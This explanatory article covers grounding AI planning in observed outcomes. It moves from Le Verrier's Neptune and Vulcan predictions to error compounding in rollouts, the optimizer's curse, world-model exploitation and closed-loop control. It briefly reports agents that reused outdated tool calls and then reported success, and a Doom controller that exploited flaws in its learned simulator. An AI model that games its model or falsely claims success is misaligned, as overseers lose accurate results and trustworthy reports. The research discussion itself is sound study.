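# Grounding AI reasoning and planning in observed outcomes and experiments

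## What it means to ground reasoning and plans in observation

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans has to predict what its actions will do, based on what it already believes. Grounding means checking those beliefs and plans against observations of the world, so that the system or the people running it can find and correct wrong predictions. The problem is older than computers. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made a prediction in 1846 that observations confirmed, and another in 1859 that they did not.

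Uranus had puzzled astronomers for decades because its motion did not match their calculations. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations proposed at the time: faulty old observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium in space, a massive moon, a law of gravity that changes far from the Sun, and an unseen planet. Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the recorded deviations, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory asking him to look there. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, and just after midnight they found one that was not on the chart. By the following night it had moved. Neptune was within one degree of the predicted position. Krajnović gives the difference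 as 59 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) gives it as 52.

Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's law predicted. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, shifts by 574 arcseconds a century. According to MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, the pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of those under Newton's law. In September 1859 Le Verrier proposed the same sort of cause as before, which MacTutor's *12th September* describes as either an undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit or a belt of asteroids too close to the Sun to see. An amateur, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small black dot cross the Sun, and in January 1860 Le Verrier announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan. Other observers reported sightings too. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That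 Wasn't* recounts that they now had reason to track any spot on the Sun, however small. Astronomers were still searching for Vulcan during eclipses in 1908, but it does not exist. Le Verrier had assumed that Newton's law was correct, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the 43 arcseconds by changing the law of gravity.

The same man made both inferences by applying the same law to the same kind of discrepancy, and nothing in his 1859 reasoning marks it as the bad one. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) describes both cases as a choice between adding a new entity and changing the theory. Astronomers learned from observation which choice was right in each case. For Uranus it was the new entity, and an earlier proposal by Friedrich Bessel to alter the law of gravity failed. For Mercury it was a change to the theory.

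### The terms

A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The case for Vulcan can be written as a deduction: Newton's law holds exactly, the known bodies leave 43 arcseconds unexplained, and only an unknown mass could supply them, so there is an unknown mass. This argument is valid but unsound, because Newton's law does not hold exactly so near the Sun.

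The argument for Neptune was also unsound. Le Verrier took his starting distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, which put the next one at about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. His final orbit had a mean distance of about 36, while Neptune's is 30. The planet he described had roughly twice Neptune's mass and took 217 years to orbit the Sun, compared with Neptune's 165. He still got its position right because fitting the irregularities in Uranus's motion had forced his mistaken orbit close to the true one in those years. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident", but Krajnović thinks that undersells a solid prediction. An argument with a false premise can still reach a true conclusion, but it can't guarantee one. Galle's night of observation tested the planet's direction but not its distance,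 so the error in distance went undetected until astronomers had enough further sightings to calculate an orbit.

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict what will happen next or what an action will do. Le Verrier's consisted of Newton's law and a list of bodies with their masses and orbits. In a machine, it might be a physics simulator or a trained neural network. It might also be one part of a language model, which is a program trained to predict text. A plan is a course of action that a system chooses for its predicted results, so the plan depends on every assumption in the world model, including any that nobody has written down.

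An observation is a reading of the current state of something, taken by eye, by instrument, or by a program inspecting the files it works on. An experiment changes something in order to observe the result. Galle could only observe, because nobody can move a planet to see how Uranus responds. Feedback is an observation of an outcome that reaches the person or system that made the prediction or plan in time to change it.

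People in AI also use "grounding" in two other senses. Software companies often mean that a language model's answer rests on documents it can cite. This is useful, but the documents can be wrong. In 1860, a system could have accurately cited Le Verrier's announcement of Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Philosophers and cognitive scientists ask how words get their meaning, which they call the symbol grounding problem. A system could solve this problem, so that its word "planet" refers to planets, and still be wrong about how many planets there are.

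### The argument in five steps

The case for grounding AI systems in outcomes runs as follows, with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Valid reasoning passes on the truth of its premises to its conclusion, and it cannot repair a false premise.
2. The premises of a plan come from past observation or from training data, and some of them are false or out of date.
3. Planning enlarges these errors.
4. Comparing predictions with outcomes can expose them.
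5. So a system that acts in the world needs feedback from outcomes that is available, informative and actually used.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, since it nearly restates what "valid" means. Reasoning can, however, show that a set of premises contradicts itself, so at least one of them must be false. A reasoner can also reject a false premise because it conflicts with something better established, but then the correction comes from another premise, which must have its own source.

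Step 2 is hard to deny in general, but people disagree about how much it matters in a given job. It can matter a lot even for recent, first-hand knowledge. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as calling other programs) software tools, then changed the tools without announcing it. After the change, agents with a record of past successes failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. Where the documentation was incomplete, though, experience had made agents succeed in the first place. The same memory can therefore help an agent at one time and mislead it later, and the agent can't tell from the memory alone whether it still holds.

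How fast errors grow as a plan gets longer (step 3) depends on the model and the planner, and researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice.

Philosophers have argued about step 4 for more than a century. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other laws. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that something in the group is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault's experiment indicated the reverse. Duhem held that this result counted against the particle theory and the other assumptions behind the prediction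 as a group, and that physicists could have revised the particle theory to agree with the result if they had wanted to.

When the crossings that Le Verrier forecast for Vulcan failed to happen, he adjusted the planet's orbit and forecast new ones. That looks stubborn now, but adjusting the list of planets and keeping the law of gravity had worked in 1846. Lahav and Massimi report that philosophers disagreed about the episode. Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to try to refute their theories, described the appeal to a new planet as a way of protecting Newton's theory from refutation. Imre Lakatos replied that scientists hardly ever drop a theory over a single bad result, and that they should be judged on whether their adjustments lead to new predictions that come true. Neptune passes this test and Vulcan fails it, but scientists can apply the test only after checking the new predictions.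 Step 4 therefore uses the words "can expose", since a mismatch shows that there is an error somewhere but finding it takes more work.

The conclusion requires three properties of feedback, and in practice feedback can have some without the others. Availability depends partly on time, since a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to act. Feedback can arrive promptly and still be uninformative. *Echo* (2026) makes this point about agents in open settings such as a digital workspace, which see what changed after they acted but get no automatic signal of whether the change met the goal.

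A system can also have feedback and fail to use it. In the summer of 1846, James Challis was searching for Neptune from Cambridge and recorded it on 4 and 12 August without recognizing it. When he compared the two nights to check his method, he stopped at star number 39, satisfied that the method worked, before reaching Neptune at number 49. Similarly, Xu and Yin's experienced agents copied their earlier call even when the tool's definition showed the change, and then reported success. Milder cases are easy to find. In the unfamiliar games of *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), human players followed a worse round with a new personal best 33% of the time, while agents did so 22% of the time.

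One can accept all four premises and still object to the word "needs". A system that makes small, reversible choices in a well-understood field may do fine with old assumptions. Some also hold that a strong enough reasoner could replace most new observation with thought.

### Silver and Sutton on inherited assumptions

The best-known recent argument for learning from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by Silver and Sutton, who work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. They argue that in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, systems trained on human text are approaching the limit of what that text can teach, because it cannot contain new theorems or technologies. They expect the next large gains to come from data that agents generate by acting and observing the results.

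"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a system trained to imitate human thought, or to match the answers of human experts, may inherit the flawed assumptions in that thought. A system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit things. One trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in theistic terms. With the thought of 300 years ago it might have used Newtonian mechanics, and with that of 50 years ago, quantum mechanics. The paper says that moving beyond each way of thinking required people to form hypotheses, run experiments, observe the results and revise their principles. Without testing its ideas against the world, it argues, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

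Silver and Sutton propose two remedies. The first is a world model that the agent keeps correcting as its predictions fail. A health assistant, for example, might predict how a user's heart rate and sleep will respond if it recommends a local gym, and then compare the prediction with data from the user's devices. The second is to base rewards, the signals that score a learning system's performance, on measured consequences. Today an expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. For a cake recipe, Silver and Sutton would rather rely on someone who has eaten the cake than on an expert who has only read the recipe. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) endorses their case for agents that gather their own data, and contrasts this approach with training on fixed datasets that people have collected and labelled.

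The historical example is a thought experiment, and its last step is odd because physicists have not overturned quantum mechanics. The Newtonian step is the convincing one. A system trained on the astronomy of 1859 would very likely have proposed Vulcan, because the best astronomer of the day did. The animist step is weaker than it looks. People 5,000 years ago farmed and hunted and saw the outcomes every day, yet animism survived. A lot of experience was evidently not enough; somebody had to set up a test that the old idea could fail. Human text also contains many records of such tests, so a system trained on it learns corrections along with mistakes.

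Silver and Sutton's main evidence from AI is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for the value of feedback, but weaker evidence for learning from the physical world, where nothing checks an answer as quickly or reliably as a formal system checks a proof. Silver and Sutton acknowledge part of the difficulty when they note that earlier trial-and-error systems mastered games and simulations but did not go on to solve open-ended problems, and that training on human data gave AI its breadth. They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

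Someone could accept most of this and still object that a reasoner usually lacks the right idea, which more outcomes will not supply. The best example is Neptune. The French astronomer Jérôme Lalande recorded it twice in May 1795 but marked the sightings as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved. Others logged it in 1845 and 1846 without recognising it. Astronomers identified the planet only after Le Verrier, working from existing records of Uranus, told Galle where to point the telescope, and two nights of new observation confirmed his prediction.

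Duhem's point also supports this side. If a failed prediction does not show which belief to change, people have to choose on some basis other than the data. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that they generally choose the revision that disturbs their central beliefs least. By that rule, they would prefer a new planet to a new theory of gravity both times, with no indication that the second case was different. Defenders of the opposing view can answer that Einstein's correction was itself a feat of reasoning, and that the discrepancy it explained had been on record for more than fifty years.

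## How planning enlarges the errors in a world model

Le Verrier's orbit for Neptune gave nearly the right position in 1846 but too long a year, so his predictions would have become less accurate over the decades. An AI system that plans many steps ahead has the same difficulty, because it builds each prediction on the one before and the errors accumulate. A planner also picks the plan with the best predicted result from many possible plans, which favours plans whose results the world model overestimates.

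### How errors accumulate over a rollout

A rollout is a sequence of predicted steps, each computed from the one before. Two assumptions are enough to limit how far a rollout can stray from what really happens. The first is that when the model is given the true current state, its prediction of the next state is off by at most e. The second is that in the real world, taking the same action from two different states leads to states at most L times as far apart. L is called a Lipschitz constant, and it measures how sensitive the outcome is to the starting state.

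After any step, the gap between prediction and reality has two sources. The old gap carries over, multiplied by at most L, and the model adds a fresh error of at most e:

new gap ≤ L × old gap + e

The rollout starts from a known state, so the gap begins at zero. It is at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps the terms form a geometric series, which has a standard sum:

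gap after H steps ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

At L = 1 the last expression becomes zero divided by zero, but the series is then just H ones added together, so the limit on the gap is eH. Here is what the formula gives when the one-step error is 0.01:

| Sensitivity L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
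| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

The three rows hardly differ after five steps, but after fifty the largest entry is more than a hundred times the smallest. When L is below 1, small differences shrink, as when a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it started. The gap then can't exceed e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here, however long the rollout runs. When L is above 1, small differences grow, as they do for a pencil balanced on its tip. A better model then helps less than one might hope, because halving e halves the limit on the gap, but at L = 1.1 a long rollout doubles it again in about seven more steps.

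These are worst-case figures, because the derivation allows every error to be in the same direction. If the errors at L = 1 were random, with a typical size of 0.01 and no preferred direction, they would partly cancel, and the typical gap after 50 steps would be about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

Experiments with learned models show much the same pattern. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict one step of various simulated systems and then ran the predictions forward. One was an artificial three-variable system whose stability they could set. The error soon levelled off in the stable versions, but in the truly unstable ones it grew so fast that they could not practically compute or plot it. They also varied the noise, the number of variables, the training data and the type of network, and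 concluded that the system's own dynamics most affected how the error grew. Engineers can lower e by gathering data and training better models, but L therefore depends mostly on the system they are modelling. They can also keep H small, for instance by replanning from a fresh observation, which resets the gap.

### From wrong predictions to wrong values

A planner usually needs an estimate of how much reward a course of action will bring, not the exact state 50 steps from now. A model can get many details wrong and still predict that reward accurately. The standard result on how model errors affect predicted reward is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

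The lemma concerns a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each state. Let V be the total reward that the policy really earns on average, and V̂ the total that the model predicts. Both totals count a reward one step later as worth γ times as much, where γ is a number a little below 1. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon; at γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Suppose that the model misjudges the reward of any single step by at most r, that it misjudges the probability of any set of next states by at most q, and that rewards lie between 0 and R. Then, in a common modern form of the lemma:

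|V̂ − V| ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γqR/(1 − γ)²

The effect of mistakes about rewards grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of mistakes about what happens next grows in proportion to its square. The square arises because at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps there is a chance of up to q that the model diverges from the world, after which it may be wrong about all the remaining reward, which can be as much as R/(1 − γ).

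If γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1 per step, and a model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.1 percent, the lemma allows an error of up to 9.9 in the total reward. That is about 10 percent of the maximum possible total, which is 100. With γ = 0.9, the same model can be off by at most 0.09 out of a maximum of 10, which is under 1 percent.

The formula overstates the possible error when the model is bad. If q is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, it gives an upper bound of 990 on the error in a total that is at most 100, so it rules nothing out. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a replacement that grows less than proportionally with q and is as tight as possible, even in its constants.

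A more practical weakness is that r and q are the largest errors over all states and actions, including ones the system has never encountered, so nobody can measure them. People can only measure how well the model predicts the data they have. The 2022 survey therefore gives a second version of the lemma, in which the error has two terms: the model's average error on the recorded data, and the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. This version matters more for planning because a planner is meant to find better behaviour than the recorded behaviour. The further it moves from the recorded behaviour, the less it can rely on the model's accuracy on that data.

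### Long chains of reasoning

People often make a similar argument about chains of reasoning. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, then a chain of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step has accuracy p, the success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after about 693 steps at 99.9%. So a gain of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

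The obvious objection to both uses is that errors are not independent and can be corrected. Suppose that a system makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten, and on the tenth gets each step wrong 10% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step chains without error, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. Or suppose that it makes random mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its effective accuracy is then 99.9% per step, and it completes 100 steps successfully about 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues accept that the formula is only illustrative, and they went on to measure how language models actually perform.

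Their task needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly. But by turn 15, even the best one in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. The models had no trouble with only looking up numbers or only adding two of them, but they made mistakes when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

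Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant p failed. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. With an entirely correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did at that turn, even though each new step was no harder. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue a text with whatever is most likely to come next, which in a text full of mistakes is more mistakes.

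Models trained to reason at length before answering, however, were not always affected by earlier errors. The Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were equally accurate at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns from the record also helped the other models. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, because they made mistakes in the checking too. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

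So earlier errors can raise the later error rate, but this depends on how developers train and run the model. It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures on three tests with more realistic tasks, and judged that something similar had occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They note that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

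This experiment isolates mistakes in carrying out a plan, because everything in the dictionary was true and the errors came from the model's own work. A reasoner that starts from a false premise can carry out every step perfectly and still wrongly conclude that Vulcan exists. Checking its own arithmetic can correct mistakes in the steps, but not a false premise.

### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

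Accumulated errors make the forecast for any given plan less accurate, but they need not make forecasts too high on average, since some would be too high and others too low. The chosen plan still tends to do worse than forecast, because picking the plan with the best forecast favors plans whose forecasts are too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for business decisions. Suppose three projects are worth the same, and an analyst's estimates of their values are unbiased (right on average) but contain random errors. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimate will pick the one the analyst overrated most, or underrated least. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average excess rises to 1.54 standard deviations with ten projects and,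 by the same calculation, 2.51 with a hundred.

The result also holds when the options are not equal, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows with a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The option the manager chose has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, or the manager would not have chosen it, and a true value no higher. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. The best option's excess is zero on average, because its estimate is unbiased and nobody used the estimates to single it out. The chosen option's average excess must therefore be zero or more.

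Real differences between the options shrink the effect. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The manager chose the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment was 0.54. They had first published a figure of 0.22 for this case, but a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out a mistake in their simulation model. The disappointment in their published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) is larger and shrinks more slowly as the options move apart.

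It also matters whether the errors are shared. If an oil company compares ways of developing a field and overestimates the oil in the ground, every option looks too good by a similar amount, and the ranking may not change. Only errors that differ between options can lead to the wrong choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal explains, using charities, that a very uncertain estimate can more easily rank above a reliable one by luck.

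The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates it with an agent that can go right and end the game with a reward of 0, or go left to a place with many possible actions. Each of those actions gives an average reward of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1, so going left is the worse choice. But after a few tries, some of the actions will have given high rewards by chance, and an agent that judges the place by whichever action looks best so far will go left.

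A planner faces far more options than a manager does. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 4^10 plans, or just over a million. If the errors in their estimated values were independent and normal, the estimate for the best-looking plan would be about 4.9 standard deviations too high. In practice, plans that share steps share errors, so the true figure would be lower.

Accumulation also multiplies the error from selection, because the predicted outcomes of longer rollouts have a larger standard deviation. Suppose a planner chooses among 100 equally good plans by their predicted position after 50 steps, and each step adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If L = 1, so that earlier errors don't grow, the final positions have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the chosen plan looks better than it is by about 0.18 on average. If L = 1.1, so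 that each step multiplies earlier errors by 1.1, the standard deviation is about 2.6, and the chosen plan looks better than it is by more than 6 on average.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting every estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis, with stronger adjustments for less reliable estimates. This is Bayesian updating, which weights prior expectations and new evidence by their reliability. They show that it removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim questions where the prior expectations and reliability figures would come from. The correction will be wrong if they are wrong.

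### The agent that won a game that did not exist

When the estimates come from a learned world model, people call this selection effect "model exploitation". The planner chooses plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known early demonstration.

Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They first recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that moved at random. They used these games to train one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, given the player's action. The second network could then simulate the game. They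 trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this simulation, then tested it in the real game.

In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Nothing like this works in real Doom. The learned game only approximated Doom, based on random play, and the search had led the controller to situations where the approximation failed. Ha and Schmidhuber note that they had made this easier by giving the controller the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which is something like letting a player see inside the game's program.

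To counter this, they made the learned game more random by adjusting a setting called temperature. The table gives the average survival time and its standard deviation. The real-game figures come from 100 games at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
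| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost the maximum in the learned game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. The learned monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the player did, so the controller learned nothing about dodging. Some of this failure is therefore not strictly exploitation, because the controller did not have to search for a fault in the model. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the controller had to find the moves that made the model fail.

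The table also shows the optimizer's curse in the choice of temperature. A researcher who chose the temperature with the best score in the learned game would have picked 0.10, which was the worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was better only by testing in the real game.

A controller can still learn from a faulty model. This one got the number of monsters wrong, yet a controller trained in it at temperature 1.15 beat the best score on the leaderboard. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, suggests this is because an agent that can survive in a noisier, less certain game will cope with the cleaner original. The added noise made the model less realistic, but it also made its faults harder for the controller to exploit. Too much noise made the learned game too hard to learn from, and the score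 in the real game fell to 753 at temperature 1.30.

### Short rollouts, disagreement and penalties

Added noise is one of several defences. Three others are more common, and each has a price.

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. The system starts from many different states it has observed and predicts only a few steps from each, instead of simulating a whole task from the beginning. In the earlier example with L = 1.1, stopping after 5 steps lowers the limit on the error from 11.6 to 0.06. But a five-step rollout cannot show that a move leads to trouble at step 30, so the system needs a separate estimate of how good the last predicted state is, and that estimate can be wrong too. Lambert and colleagues argue that model-based policy optimization, a well-known method, avoids compounding errors by using short horizons but gives up much of the benefit of having a model. They also report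 that most work on controllers that keep replanning uses horizons of 20 to 30 steps, often with little checking of how accurate the model still is at that distance.

A second defence is to train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and see where their predictions disagree. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, because fewer examples constrain them. Disagreement is therefore a sign that a prediction may be unreliable, and it can be measured without knowing the true outcome. An error in one model may also be absent from the others, so requiring a plan to score well in all of them makes the planner less likely to choose one that scores well only because of an error.

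Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one. A more serious problem is that models trained on the same data can share an error and make the same wrong prediction. Five astronomers who used Newton's law to calculate Mercury's orbit in 1859 would have agreed closely and all been wrong. Better estimates of uncertainty don't stop errors from accumulating either. Lambert and colleagues compared groups of models with single ones on simulated robots and found that no type was reliably best. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that models that estimate their own uncertainty help somewhat but do not fully solve the problem of exploitation.

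The third defence makes use of such a warning. The planner subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward of each plan:

adjusted score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Someone has to choose λ, the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose plan A has a predicted value of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and plan B has a predicted value of 8 with an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 1 the scores are 6 and 7, so the planner chooses B. With λ = 0.5 they are 8 and 7.5, so it chooses A. Researchers call penalizing uncertainty in this way pessimism. It matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a system has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't test a plan to find out whether it is overrated before someone uses it.

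Pessimism keeps the planner close to what the data cover, so it rules out good unfamiliar plans along with bad ones. It works only as well as the uncertainty estimate, which may be low where the models share a mistake. The model alone is not enough to set λ well, for the same reason that Ha and Schmidhuber could not set the temperature from inside the learned game.

If the system can still gather data, its designers may want to reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it when improving the model matters more than getting a good result now. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding an agent in the real environment for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, because data from those situations would improve the model.

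In 2026 these methods still only manage the problem. Model-based and offline reinforcement learning are now textbook subjects. Bista (2026) covers both in *Reinforcement Learning* and lists world models among the areas changing fastest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the Doom experiment and draws the general lesson that an agent trained inside a world model is optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. Larger models and more data reduce e and leave fewer gaps for a planner to find. But developers also want to use learned simulators for longer tasks, which raises H and gives the planner more to search through. Sinha and colleagues consider accuracy over long stretches doubly important for agents that train in environments created by generative models.

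## How feedback from outcomes corrects plans and models

Short rollouts and penalties limit the harm from a faulty world model, but they don't fix its faults. To do better, a system has to see how its actions turned out. It can then use those outcomes to correct both its current plan and the world model behind its later plans.

### A cart that falls short

A cart has to travel 50 m along a track in 50 commands. Its world model predicts that each command moves it 1 m, but the wheels slip and it moves only 0.98 m. If the controller sends all 50 commands without checking the cart's position, the cart stops at 49 m, 1 m short of the model's prediction. Engineers call this open-loop control because the controller carries out the plan without measuring the results.

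Now suppose the cart gets a position reading after every 10 commands. The first reading is 9.8 m, where the model predicted 10 m. The controller can correct for this without identifying the cause. The cart has 40.2 m to go and 40 commands left, so the controller sets each command to 1.005 m. The cart still moves 2% less than commanded, so the controller lengthens the commands again after each later reading. The cart stops at 49.79 m, about 0.2 m short, because only the 2% shortfall over the last 10.4 m goes uncorrected. This is closed-loop control, in which the controller adjusts the plan to what it measures.

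The model is still wrong, so the cart will drift just as fast between readings tomorrow. To correct the model, the cart can calculate from the first reading that it moves 98% of the commanded distance, and command 1.02 m to travel 1 m. It could then cover long stretches without a reading. But this assumes the shortfall has the same cause everywhere. If only the first 10 m of track were wet, the cart with the corrected model would overshoot by 2% on the dry part. Correcting the plan works whatever the cause, as long as the cart keeps getting readings.

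### Plan, act, measure, plan again

Model predictive control is the standard way to correct a plan continuously. The controller uses its model to search for the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps. It carries out only the first action, measures the resulting state, discards the rest and plans again from there. With a reading after every command, the cart would stop about 2 cm short, even if its model were left uncorrected. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) lists several learning systems that work this way, including PETS, which makes its predictions with a group of neural networks.

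Repeating the whole search at every step takes computation. Each measurement also gives the controller only the cart's current position, so it still depends on the model to choose what to do next. If the model omits a locked gate across the track, the controller will plan a route through the gate, find that the cart has not moved, and plan the same route again.

Language agents use a similar cycle. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model, to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that the model writes for itself. It changes nothing outside the model, so no observation follows, but it becomes part of the model's input at the next step. In one household game, a version of the agent that wrote no thoughts did not use feedback showing that a pepper shaker was not in the sink, and kept trying actions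 that could not work.

Yao and colleagues also tested the cycle on factual questions. The agent could search for a Wikipedia article and read its first five sentences, look up a phrase in the article, or give its answer. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but looks nothing up. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the agent was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more articles, the agent did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

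To find out why, they read 200 of the HotpotQA answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned and for none when it could look things up. But with lookups, faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same steps, rose from 16% to 47% of failures, and in another 23% the search returned nothing useful. Combining the methods worked best. On FEVER, accuracy reached 64.6% when the system sampled 21 answers from reasoning alone and turned to Wikipedia only if fewer than half of them agreed.

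ReAct also beat systems trained by imitation or trial and error by 34 percentage points on the household games of ALFWorld. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the claim that mixing written reasoning with action improves planning. It attributes the success on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, hurt performance. The Wikipedia results are separate evidence that looking things up reduces fabrication.

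### When readings are late or noisy

Correction can do harm if the reading is out of date. For example, a cart that moves exactly as commanded might be standing 1 m past its mark. After each reading, it moves back by the full distance shown. The table gives the cart's distance past the mark in metres, with negative numbers for positions short of the mark.

| Age of the reading | 1st command | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
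|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One command old | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two commands old | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

When its readings are old, the cart keeps correcting an error that it has already corrected. If the reading is one command old, the cart swings back and forth forever. If it is two commands old, the swings grow, and the cart does worse than if it had stayed still. One remedy is to correct less each time. If the cart moves by only a quarter of the distance shown, it settles on the mark even when the readings are two commands old, and overshoots by no more than about 0.14 m. Another remedy is to allow for the commands already sent, but the controller then needs a model to predict their effect.

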